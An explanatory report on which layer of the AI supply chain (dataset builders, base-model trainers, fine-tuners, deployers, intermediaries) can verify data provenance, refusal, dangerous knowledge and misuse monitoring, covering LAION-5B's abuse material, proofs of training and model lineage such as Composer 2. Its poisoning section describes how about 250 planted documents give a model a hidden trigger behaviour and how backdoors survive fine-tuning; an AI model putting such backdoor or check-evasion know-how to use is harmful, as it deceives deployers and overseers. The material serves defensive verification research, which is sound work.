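# Which Layer of the AI Supply Chain Can Verify Which Safety Property

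## The layers of the AI supply chain and what it takes to verify a property

An AI supply chain is the network of organisations whose data, models, computing power and software go into an AI product. Few firms build such a product alone. One organisation gathers text from the internet, another trains a general-purpose model on it, a third adapts the model to a particular trade, and a fourth releases the result to the public. Anyone who has to vouch for the product's safety therefore depends on other people's work, often done at another company and sometimes years earlier.

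Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) mapped these networks in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They started from 36 large model developers, searched the web for documents about them, and used a language model to extract the relationships described in them. More than 13,000 documents yielded about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after the researchers dropped rarely mentioned names. The map is densest around the developers where the search began, and it omits unannounced deals. The links still look more like a web than a line, since many firms are upstream of one partner and downstream of another, and user data often flows back to the developers.

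Four safety properties recur in AI supply chains, and each requires a different kind of evidence. Data provenance is the record of where training data came from and what people did to it. Absence of dangerous knowledge means that a model lacks knowledge that would help someone cause mass harm; researchers test for it with harmless proxy questions. Refusal means that a model declines harmful requests, a behaviour that later training can weaken. Misuse monitoring means watching how people use a running system in order to catch those who abuse it.

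### From raw data to a clinic's chatbot

A clinic might want a chatbot on its website to answer patients' questions about symptoms and medicines. The supply chain for that chatbot begins with a dataset builder, who collects and filters the text that a model will learn from, then publishes or sells it.

The base-model trainer, or model developer, uses that text to pretrain a language model, which is a very large network of simple computing units. The model's weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from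 scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Nobody further down the chain is going to repeat pretraining to check the result. The developer usually adds a first round of safety training, which rewards the answers people want and penalises the others.

In the example, the trainer publishes the weights, and a small software company downloads them. The company acts as the fine-tuner by continuing to train the model on a much smaller set of examples, such as a few thousand conversations between nurses and patients, until it answers the way the clinic wants. The company then has a new set of weights that nobody upstream has tested.

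The clinic is the deployer. It puts the fine-tuned model into a service, writes the instructions that precede every conversation, connects a web search so that the chatbot can look up current drug warnings, and deals with the patients. The model is now part of a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. The difference matters for checking because, with search switched on, the clinic's chatbot can draw on a page posted this morning, however carefully the dataset builder filtered the training text.

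Intermediaries stand between these four layers. The software company gets the weights from a model repository, the clinic rents computers from a cloud platform, and if the chatbot is a phone app, an app store distributes it. An intermediary may never train a model or meet a patient, but it can see or block much of what passes between those who do. Hugging Face, the best-known repository, holds more than two million models, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026). The paper also cites earlier research which found that dependencies among models are often implicit and poorly tracked.

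The layers are roles, and one firm can hold several. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes a product much like the clinic's, an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation supplies the language model, two unrelated hospitals supply the data, and the app's developer fine-tunes the model. The hospitals are dataset builders, and the developer is both fine-tuner and deployer. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts participants into six roles and finds that large companies that rent out computing power often also sell the data-processing and fine-tuning services that sit between the layers.

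### Open weights and hosted models

How the base-model trainer releases a model determines much of what anyone else can check. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, run them, inspect them and change them. Users of a hosted model send requests to a service run by the developer or an intermediary, and never hold the weights. Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model through the service, which changes weights the customers cannot see. Open-weight releases usually omit the training data and training code, so the software company in the example can inspect every weight in the base model without having seen the text it was trained on.

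Releasing a model's weights is irreversible. Deleting the model from a repository is a real obstacle for casual users, but anyone who saved the file can keep using it or post it elsewhere. The developer also can't push a fix to everyone at once, as the developer of a hosted model can, and can only publish a new version and hope that people switch. These limits matter more because the most advanced open-weight models trail the leading proprietary models by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

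### Verifying, enforcing and attesting

Verifying a property means obtaining evidence that would be different if the property were absent. Suppose the software company sends 500 harmful requests to its fine-tuned model and counts the refusals. This partially verifies that the model refuses such requests, because a model that had stopped refusing would produce a lower count. If the base-model trainer publishes a statement that it removed certain laboratory manuals from the training data, that statement is an attestation, because the trainer could publish the same statement without having removed them. In an attestation, one party vouches for a fact, by document or signature, to another party that cannot check it. Enforcing a property means being able to make it hold, or to stop the model's use when it does not.

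A party can have one of these powers and lack the others. The clinic can enforce, because it can switch its chatbot off in a minute, but it cannot verify where the pretraining text came from. If a patient asks, the clinic can only repeat what someone else has said. The base-model trainer has the data and the training records and can verify a good deal about both, but it cannot stop the clinic from using the weights once they are public.

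Cryptography can make an attestation look like a verification. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and a matching hash shows that the software company has downloaded exactly the file the trainer published. It doesn't show how the trainer produced that file, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026). With ordinary software, an outsider can in principle check this by compiling the same source code again and comparing the result bit for bit. This check doesn't work for training, because the order in which chips finish their work and the way they round numbers vary from run to run. These differences compound over millions of steps, so two runs of the same recipe end in different weights.

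A signed record of the training therefore requires trusting the signer instead of the file. If an intruder took over the training computers and planted a hidden flaw, the sabotaged model would still carry valid signatures. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest limiting attestation to the training run itself. Other steps, such as preparing the data or converting the file format, can give identical results every time, so outsiders can repeat them and compare hashes.

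Verification also comes in degrees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent auditors to check leading developers' safety claims and proposes four levels of assurance for these audits. At the lowest level, an auditor spends a few weeks or months with one system, queries several versions of the model, and accepts the company's attestations about how it trained them. The next level adds samples of the training logs, subsets of the training data and interviews with staff. The top two levels would give the auditor full access to the model's internals and eventually the means to detect deliberate deception, but they were not yet feasible when the paper was written in January 2026. Audits at that time reached only the lowest level at most, so even a good outside audit relied on the developer's own account of training.

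Interviews for *An Empirical Exploration of Trust Dynamics in LLM Supply Chains* (2024) showed that upstream organisations also trust downstream ones to use their models responsibly.

### Supply chains as graphs

Hopkins and colleagues give a formal account of what one party can know about another's work. They model a supply chain as a directed graph, G = (V, E). Each node in V is a component, which they restrict to datasets and models, and each arrow in E runs from a component to one derived from it. A component's parents are the nodes with an arrow directly to it, and its ancestors are all the nodes with a path of arrows to it. The clinic's fine-tuned model has two parents, the base model and the nurses' conversations, and one more ancestor, the pretraining data.

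The graph shows why these chains are hard to inspect. Training blends its inputs, so they don't remain separate parts of the final model. Different inputs and training steps along the chain can produce final models that behave identically, so nobody can reliably work back from a model's behaviour to its inputs. However long the clinic questioned its chatbot, it might still not be able to establish which datasets went into it.

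The maker of a component also normally knows only the component's parents and perhaps its grandparents. Hopkins and colleagues call an interaction between ancestors hidden when it happens further up the chain than the maker can see. If some of the nurses' conversations came from a web forum that was also in the pretraining data, the software company would not know that the model had been trained on the same text twice, and might mistake the resulting overconfidence for competence. The maker's control is limited too, because an upstream party sometimes makes a change that no downstream adjustment can reverse, and the maker can then only look for another supplier.

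Two case studies test what this does in practice. One concerns information that passes from firm to firm. A company sells a hiring tool that builds on other firms' services for reading and scoring CVs, and it must explain each decision to the applicant. The explanation is of a common kind, a linear approximation of how small changes in the applicant's data would move the score. Since the company cannot probe its suppliers' models directly, it takes the explanations they send and combines them with its own by the chain rule of calculus. Every one of these explanations is an estimate with some error in it. For a straight chain of d models, under some simplifying assumptions, Hopkins and colleagues prove that the expected squared error of the final explanation is at most

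C^(d−1) · e + K · (1 + C + C² + … + C^(d−2)),

where e is the error in the explanation furthest upstream, and C and K are constants that depend on the size of the explanations and the noise in them. If C is above one, the bound grows exponentially with the length of the chain. Simulations with small neural networks agreed. The more steps in the chain, and the more suppliers at each step, the further the assembled explanation drifted from the one that full access would have given. Applicants who followed it would have had to change more about themselves to reverse a rejection.

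The theorem concerns matrices of numbers, so it does not apply directly to safety reports. The cause of the problem still applies, though, because each firm lacks access to its suppliers' models and relies on what they send. Hopkins and colleagues urge care with any kind of information passed along this way.

The other case study follows a property that an upstream party has built in. It uses pictures of land birds and water birds in which the water birds mostly appear against water, so a classifier can rely on the background instead of the bird. Hopkins and colleagues trained base models under fairness constraints of varying strength that discourage this, then fine-tuned them under further constraints, producing more than 10,000 models. They show mathematically that a fine-tuner can undo the upstream constraint, but only by doing worse on its other aims. The experiments showed this effect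 too, as a stronger upstream constraint worsened the trade-off between accuracy and fairness that the fine-tuned models could reach. The fine-tuner's choice of fairness measure made less difference than the upstream party's choice.

Although bird classifiers are very different from medical chatbots, the result is evidence against assuming that a property the base-model trainer established will remain after someone else trains the model further. A test result therefore applies only to the weights that were tested.

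### What to ask of each layer

Before giving a party the job of checking a property, it makes sense to ask four things:

- Does it hold the evidence?
- Does the property survive the steps that follow?
- Can it act on a bad result?
- Does it have the skill, and a reason, to look?

A sound working rule is that a party can see and control only the components it manages itself. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, illustrate this with a hypothetical workplace mental health chatbot. An employee types a remark about feeling overwhelmed. One component fetches the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside firm's service classifies the case as a crisis, the company's server attaches a crisis plan, and an open-weight model writes the reply. The result is a formal report about a moment of stress. Anyone could download and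 study the open-weight model, but this would not explain the escalation, which began before the model received any input. Brundage and colleagues similarly conclude that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if the underlying model has also been audited.

A property can be lost even when nobody retrains the model. If someone at the clinic relaxes a filter, adds a tool or rewrites the standing instructions, an earlier finding no longer describes the running chatbot, although the weights are the same. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. They also warn that safe components can combine into an unsafe system. A model that refuses a harmful request in a plain chat may still contribute to the harm inside software that chains many steps and tools together. Conversely, strong controls around a risky model can keep the risk low. So the software company's results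 from testing the fine-tuned model on its own machines, without web search, may not apply to the chatbot that patients use.

The power to act depends on timing and on who runs the computers. A dataset builder can drop a document before training begins but can do nothing about models already trained on it. A cloud platform can close the clinic's account. Because the clinic uses downloaded weights, the model's developer can't cut off its access or change the model, both of which it could do if the clinic used a hosted model.

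Those with the skill to verify a safety property are often not those with the strongest motive to do so. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, observe that developers know the limits of their models but not how others will use them, while deployers, who adapt the models to the settings where harm occurs, are often smaller and less technically capable. Users understand their own purposes best but may never hear of failures already found further up the supply chain. A clinic, for example, has good reason to care whether its chatbot gives dangerous advice, but probably has nobody on staff who could test it properly. Large developers do have such people, but Brundage and colleagues point to a conflict of interest, because the company that judges whether its model is safe enough is also competing on capability, speed and market position, and its safety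 team can come under pressure to narrow a review or sign it off early so that a launch can go ahead.

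## Checking where training data came from

The dataset builder is best placed to check training data, because it handles every item before a model learns from it. Someone who buys or downloads the finished dataset can search its contents, but can't tell which website an unlabelled file came from unless the builder recorded it. Outsiders who have only the trained model's weights can't search the data, so they depend on statistical tests or on proofs that the trainer prepared in advance.

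### The dataset builder's procedure

A careful builder works through five steps:

1. Record the source of each item, with its web address, the date of collection and any licence.
2. Compare every item with lists of known illegal material, then report and delete the matches.
3. Run filters, usually classifiers and keyword searches, to catch unwanted material that is on no list. Some builders also filter out dangerous topics at this stage.
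4. Compute a cryptographic hash of every remaining file, so that anyone with a copy can detect later changes.
5. Publish the record of sources, filters and hashes. Some laws oblige model developers to publish a summary of their training data.

Hash matching compares items with lists of known illegal material. A cryptographic hash identifies only exact copies, since changing a single pixel changes the whole hash. Microsoft's PhotoDNA instead computes a perceptual hash, a fingerprint of how a picture looks, so a resized copy usually still matches. Child-protection organisations keep databases of fingerprints for known child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and a builder can check its images against them without anyone looking at a picture. Researchers need such a method because the law bars most US institutions from viewing the material even to verify it, according to a news article in the AI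 Incident Database. Hash matching can't find an image that no organisation has catalogued.

Amazon's experience shows why it matters to record where training data came from, as well as to match it against known abuse material. Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) reports that Amazon found hundreds of thousands of suspected items in data it had gathered for its AI models. Amazon removed them before training and reported them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects such reports in the US. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society puts the number at 380,000 for the first half of 2025 alone, all automatic matches with known material.

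The matching worked, but the reports were of little use to the police. Amazon said the material came from external sources and that it could give no further details, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* says Amazon told reporters that about 99.97% of the reports came from scanning "non-proprietary training data". Child safety officials told Bloomberg that the missing information could keep investigators from finding perpetrators and protecting victims. Other dataset builders also get no warning about which sources to avoid.

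### LAION-5B

LAION, a German non-profit, assembled the image dataset LAION-5B in 2022 from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It contains 5.8 billion links to images, each paired with text, and anyone training on it downloads the images from those links. LAION filtered the dataset for abuse material before releasing it, but its leaders had known since at least 2021 that some might get through, according to chat messages described in 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*.

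In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research group, published Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, which showed that some image generation models had been trained on child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The investigators worked mainly with PhotoDNA and similar tools and did not view abuse images, according to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. They reported their matches to NCMEC, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) confirmed them where it could. They found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them.

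Developers had already trained Stable Diffusion, one of the most popular image generators, on the dataset. LAION researchers had used LAION datasets to train openCLIP, a family of models that match pictures with captions. It is uncertain how much the abuse images changed any of these models. The Stanford report, quoted by 404 Media, says that a drastic effect is unproven, since a model can combine what it learned separately about sexual activity and about children, but that some influence is likely. Partnership on AI (2024), in a case study on the child-safety group Thorn, calls Stable Diffusion 1.5 a uniquely high risk because its training data included abuse images and mixed adult sexual images with ordinary pictures of children.

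LAION withdrew LAION-5B and an older dataset, LAION-400M, and urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it. It could not recall the copies or change the models trained on them. LAION complains that it learned of the findings from the press a day before publication, which left it almost no time to act (LAION, 2024).

The repair took eight months. LAION obtained 2.2 million hashes of known material from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline, and 14 million from C3P. It compared these with hashes of every image in the dataset, so it didn't have to open any links. It had computed the dataset's hashes in March 2023 to guard against someone swapping the picture behind a link.

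The C3P list produced 1,129 matches and the IWF list 18. Thiel supplied another 3,114 hashes from the Stanford investigation, and these produced 1,714 matches. Because the lists overlap, the total was 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had reported as validated. LAION thinks about 1,200 of the 2,236 links were already dead, and it describes the total as an upper bound.

That bound covers only material that the partner organisations knew of in July 2024, and LAION's own figures are a reason for caution. The IWF and C3P lists together produced at most 1,147 of the links. At least 1,089 links, nearly half the total, were therefore found only through Thiel's much shorter list. The IWF and C3P hashes identify exact files, whereas the Stanford team had also used perceptual hashes and analysed the images by other means.

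LAION's original filters included a classifier that scored each image from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be unsafe. Most of the images that Thiel found scored above 0.95, so a cut-off there would have removed them, but it would have missed 92 lower-scoring images for which Thiel also sent hashes. LAION concluded that filters alone are too unreliable and that builders should get hash lists from expert organisations.

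On 30 August 2024 LAION released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, with 5,526,641,167 pairs. Besides the 2,236 links, LAION had removed tens of millions of others as a precaution. One version leaves out pairs that both score above 0.95 and contain suspicious keywords, about 65 million. A stricter version lowers the cut-off to 0.45 and leaves out about 176 million, which removes most of the pornography. Anyone with an old copy can compare it with the new release and delete whatever is missing. The comparison doesn't reveal which links were illegal, because those couple of thousand are mixed in with tens of millions of harmless ones.

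An outsider found the problem only because the dataset was public. Nobody at Stanford could have run the same check on a company's private collection. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) treated the case as an extreme example of a wider problem, that AI developers don't keep or don't share clear records of their training data.

### Why a buyer's spot check fails

A trainer that receives a dataset might hope to check a random sample instead of the whole. In the original LAION-5B, the share of matching links was p = 2,236 / 5.8 billion, or about 0.39 per million. A random sample of one million pairs would therefore contain 0.4 such links on average, and the chance that it contained none is

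(1 − p)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−0.39) ≈ 0.68,

or about two in three. For a 95% chance of catching at least one link, the buyer would have to draw about 7.8 million pairs.

A clean sample also proves little. If a buyer checks a million pairs and finds no bad links, the whole dataset could still contain up to three per million, or about 17,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. Finding one bad link would show that there was a problem, but not where the others were. The buyer also needs the hash lists to recognise a bad link. To verify this property, the buyer has to scan the whole dataset, as Amazon did, or else accept the builder's attestation.

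### A few hundred documents can change a model

Rare items in the training data can affect how a model behaves as well as whether its training was legal. Data poisoning means planting documents in that data to give a model a hidden behaviour, often one that appears only after a trigger phrase. Ordinary testing can miss this behaviour because the model works normally without the phrase.

Earlier research assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the training data, which for a large model means an enormous number of documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, but 100 were not. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.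 The poisoned documents taught the models a harmless behaviour, which was to produce gibberish after a trigger.

Spot checks are even weaker against poisoning than against illegal images. The largest models in the experiment trained on 260 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. A random sample of a million tokens would have about a one in a thousand chance of including one of the 250 poisoned documents, and no list of known hashes would flag them.

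The figure of 250 documents may not hold for more complicated behaviours. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tried to plant one in a model with 4 billion parameters. With 50,000 poisoned documents, or 0.01% of the training data, the behaviour appeared for only 0.8% of prompts at the end of training, even over 32 attempts at each prompt. When poisoned text made up 0.1% of the data, the behaviour appeared for 20% of prompts. Each figure comes from a single training run, so both are rough. Still, an attacker who wants a more complicated behaviour may need far more documents, which a builder is more likely to notice.

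### Testing a finished model for its training data

Someone who has only the finished model can try to tell whether a given record was in its training data, which is called membership inference. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, studied the basic form of the attack, in which the attacker can only send inputs to the model and read its predictions. They trained a second model to recognise how the target model's predictions differ between records it was trained on and other records. One of their test cases was a set of hospital discharge records, where a person's presence in the data is itself sensitive.

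Many later attacks use the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, because models tend to have a lower loss on text they were trained on. This signal is weak for language models. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) scaled up one of the strongest attacks, which requires training many reference models for comparison, to language models with up to 1 billion parameters. The attack beat chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. AUC is the probability that the attack scores a random training text higher than a random unused text, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

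Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that even much better attacks would not prove that a model was trained on a given text. An accuser has to show that the test has a low false positive rate, which is the chance that it would accuse a developer who never used the text. Measuring that rate directly would require retraining the model many times without the text. Outsiders can't do this because they don't know what else was in the training data and couldn't afford the retraining.

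There are shortcuts, but Zhang and colleagues find fault with each. An accuser can compare how well the model predicts the disputed articles with how well it predicts articles that appeared after the developer stopped collecting data, but the model may predict the later articles less well only because they cover newer events. An author could instead compare a published text with unpublished drafts, but publishing a text changes the rest of the web, which the model also trains on. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could as easily have called him Leo Osborne. Even if a developer removed every excerpt of the books from its data, its model would still rate "Harry Potter" as far more likely than "Leo Osborne", because encyclopaedia pages, reviews and fan writing all mention Harry.

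Dataset inference applies the idea to a whole collection. The tester combines many weak signals and compares the result with the result for similar data that the model can't have trained on. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) tests this on models that make predictions from tables, such as financial or medical records. No single signal was very useful, but combining hundreds gave an AUC of up to 0.99 for some models. One signal comes from showing the model rows from the table with false labels, since a model that trained on the table may still give the right answer.

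The weak point is the comparison data. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) observes that data owners rarely keep a matching set in reserve, and that a slight mismatch leads to false accusations. It proposes generating artificial comparison text, which can introduce its own mismatch. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) tests a model using only its written answers. The tester fine-tunes the model on part of the suspect data and measures how far the answers shift, but still has to calibrate the result on text that the model has certainly never trained on. The method in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) stops working if the trainer used fewer than half of the samples. The Harry Potter objection also applies to whole datasets, although it is weaker for private tables that nobody has quoted.

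Data owners can get sound evidence if they prepare before they publish. Zhang and colleagues recommend planting a canary, a random string that means nothing to anyone. A news site could, for example, add a random nine-digit number to an article. Later it computes the model's loss on all the possible numbers, or on a large sample of them, and ranks the results. If the model never trained on the article, the published number is no different from the others, so the false positive rate is at most

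k / N,

where N is the number of possible strings and k is the rank that the published string has to reach. To keep the rate to 1%, the owner accuses the developer only if the published number ranks in the top 1%. Zhang and colleagues also accept statistical watermarks in the text, and long passages that a model reproduces word for word.

All of these tests check for material the tester already has. A clinic worried that its chatbot's base model was trained on stolen records doesn't have those records to test with, and even if it did, a negative result would be weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on them.

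### Proving which data a trainer used

The base-model trainer can produce much better evidence, because it has the data and can keep records while it trains. Such evidence can tie a model to a dataset, but it can't establish that the dataset was lawful or clean. A perfect proof that Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-5B would not have revealed the abuse images in the dataset. Poisoned documents would also go undetected if they were part of the data the trainer declared. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about tools that certify where a program got its data. Such a tool can confirm that a weather report came from a certain website, but not that it was raining.

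Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call their approach proof of training data. It involves a trainer and an auditor whom the trainer trusts with its secrets:

1. Before training, the trainer hashes every document and uses the hashes to compute a random seed, which sets the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one document changes the whole order, so the trainer can't easily find a different dataset later that fits the same run.
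2. During training, the trainer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals.
3. Afterwards, the trainer gives the auditor the data, the training code and the checkpoints.
4. The auditor recomputes the seed and tests a small sample of the documents for signs of memorisation.
5. The auditor looks for suspicious jumps between checkpoints and repeats the training for those stretches. Since two runs never match exactly, the auditor accepts a small distance between the old result and the new one.

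The memorisation test works because a model briefly overfits to whatever it has just trained on. Choi and colleagues measure this for a document d and weights W as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d.

In an accurate training record, M is highest at the checkpoint right after the model trained on d, and then fades. Invented checkpoints lack this pattern. Records that join two training runs also lack it, because the weights after the join show no memorization of the documents listed before the join.

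The experiments used GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, and published checkpoints of models with up to 1 billion parameters. The new tests added 1.3% to the computation needed for training, and repeating stretches of training adds more. The main gap is undisclosed data, because the auditor can't run the memorisation test on documents it doesn't have and must instead find the right stretches to repeat. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches would escape detection, and that their method therefore can't detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the data doesn't exist before training begins.

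### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer convince outsiders that it ran a computation correctly without showing them the private inputs. The trainer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the data and starting weights that prevents it from changing them later. It then expresses each training step as a set of equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy them all. Checking the proof takes seconds at most. *zkDL* (2023) presented the first proof of this kind for deep learning. The data and weights stay hidden, but *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the public proof essentially contains the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

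The trainer does almost all of the computation that a proof requires. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that one system takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove a single fine-tuning step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. The system covers only low-rank fine-tuning, which saves computation by leaving the base model fixed and training a small add-on. At that speed, a job of 1,000 steps would need 34 to 69 hours of proving. A company that fine-tunes a model for a clinic could perhaps accept the delay. Pretraining changes every weight over far more data, and none of the training systems tabulated in the paper proves the full pretraining of a large language model.

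*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) connects such a proof to data provenance. The commitment covers a manifest that lists the data sources, their licences and a quota for each, and the proof shows that the fine-tuning kept to the quotas. Each step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove, and the final check takes less than 200 milliseconds. These speeds are hard to compare with others because Xia and colleagues list the model's size as not reported. The proof doesn't check whether the manifest is accurate, so it would still pass if a dataset builder labelled scraped medical records as licensed.

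Proving less about the training process takes less computation. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) links a fine-tuned model to a dataset signed by an authority, such as a hospital, without proving each training step. It generates a proof in under a second without revealing the data or the weights. The proof gives a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its final state without exposure to the signed data. Even if this guarantee holds, the model may also have trained on other data.

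Trusted hardware, meaning chips that run a program in isolation and sign a statement of what they ran, is much faster than any of these proofs. But it requires everyone to trust the chip's manufacturer and the design of the isolated environment, as Xia and colleagues note.

### Training witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), published in September, describes a faster method. Recording software runs alongside the trainer's own program and adds a signed entry to a log after every training step. The entry contains fingerprints of the data in that step and of the weights before and after it. Each entry depends on the one before, so nobody can alter or drop one later without breaking the chain. The software repeats a random 1% of the steps to check that they produce the recorded result. An outsider can then verify the log with little computation and look up whether a particular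 text was in the training data.

What an outsider can check depends on what the trainer discloses. If the trainer releases the data, the training method and the weights, an outsider can check that the training used the declared data and no other. If the trainer releases only the weights, as most open-weight developers do, an outsider can still check that certain texts, such as the questions in a benchmark, were absent from the training data.

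Liu and Sharma tested models with between 100 million and 2 billion parameters. At the largest size, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The method also caught secret additions to the data, which the memorisation test misses. If a trainer adds undeclared text to k steps, repeating 1% of steps at random catches at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.99^k, which is 92% for 250 steps but only about 10% for 10 steps. A trainer or verifier who wants more certainty has to repeat more steps.

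The recording software runs in scrambled form on the trainer's own computers. The method's low overhead depends on Liu and Sharma's assumption that the trainer can't alter the software, extract its code or imitate its behaviour. A full cryptographic proof could replace the scrambled program, but would be slower. The main experiments ran on only two graphics chips, far fewer than the developer of a leading model uses. Because the log has to start with the first training step, developers can't use the method to certify models they have already trained.

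## Checking which model a product is built on

A safety check on a base model applies only to products that contain that model. Suppose the software company tells the clinic that its chatbot started from a model with a complete training log. If the company started from a different model, neither the log nor the trainer's tests apply to the chatbot. The clinic therefore needs to know the chatbot's model lineage, the chain of earlier models from which its weights or training text derive.

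Flaws in a base model can pass to the models built on it. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers planted hidden behaviours in a model's weights. Some survived fine-tuning, and some passed to a second model that learned from the first. The experiments don't show that every trait survives, but they do show that renaming a model and training it further doesn't establish that a flaw is gone. A deployer that doesn't know its product's lineage also can't tell whether a newly discovered flaw in a base model affects that product.

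### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

In March 2026 the American company Anysphere released Composer 2, a model for its coding program, Cursor. The launch post, *Introducing Composer 2*, called the model "frontier-level at coding" and credited the improvement to "our first continued pretraining run". Continued pretraining means training an existing model on more text, but the post did not name that model.

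A developer who posts as Fynn identified the underlying model within hours, according to VentureBeat. Fynn sent Cursor's network traffic through a proxy, a program that can record whatever passes through it, and found a request with an internal model name that included "kimi-k2p5-rl". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and RL stands for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

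Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, confirmed the connection the same day. Robinson said the Kimi base accounted for about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2, and Cursor's own training for the rest. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called the omission a mistake. Moonshot said Cursor had used the model through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, which hosts models. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) states that Cursor continued pretraining Kimi K2.5, mostly on code. Rush thanks the Kimi team in *A technical report on Composer 2*, Cursor's summary of that document.

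Fynn's method depended on an oversight by Cursor, which had blocked this kind of interception for the previous model, Composer 1.5, and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well. The name Fynn found was good evidence of the model's origin because Cursor had no reason to invent it, but Cursor could have used a neutral name that revealed nothing about the origin.

Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* reported that two committees of the US House of Representatives opened an inquiry into Anysphere and Airbnb in April. They later added the delivery company DoorDash. In November the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) warned that companies can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. According to Constantin's (2026) *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*,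 Anysphere told the committees it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models but gave no timetable. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes that Composer 2.5, like its predecessor, Composer 2, started from Kimi K2.5.

A company that learns late which base model a product is built on may need months to replace it. DoorDash told the committees that it had 25 Chinese model families in substantial use. It could replace most of them almost at once, but replacing one inside a larger system could take up to six months.

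### Comparing weights

Someone who has the weights of two models can test whether one descends from the other. Training from scratch starts with random numbers, so two models that different developers train this way have unrelated weights, even if their designs are identical. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so they still resemble the parent's.

Cisco, a maker of networking equipment and security software, released a free tool for this test in April 2026, the Model Provenance Kit. It first compares the two models' configuration files, which list features such as the number and size of the layers. This settles some cases quickly, but many developers use the same standard design. For the remaining cases the kit makes five measurements on the weights:

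- It compares the geometry of the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model.
- It compares the lengths of the embeddings, which reflect how often each token appeared in training.
- It compares the normalisation layers, small components that fine-tuning barely changes.
- It compares how the overall size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last.
- It compares a sample of individual weights directly.

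The direct comparison uses cosine similarity. If a and b are the lists of weights from corresponding layers, then

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when the lists are proportional and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The kit combines the five measurements into a score between 0 and 1, and Cisco's tests treated 0.70 as the dividing line between related and unrelated models. The score ignores the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, because independent developers often use the same one.

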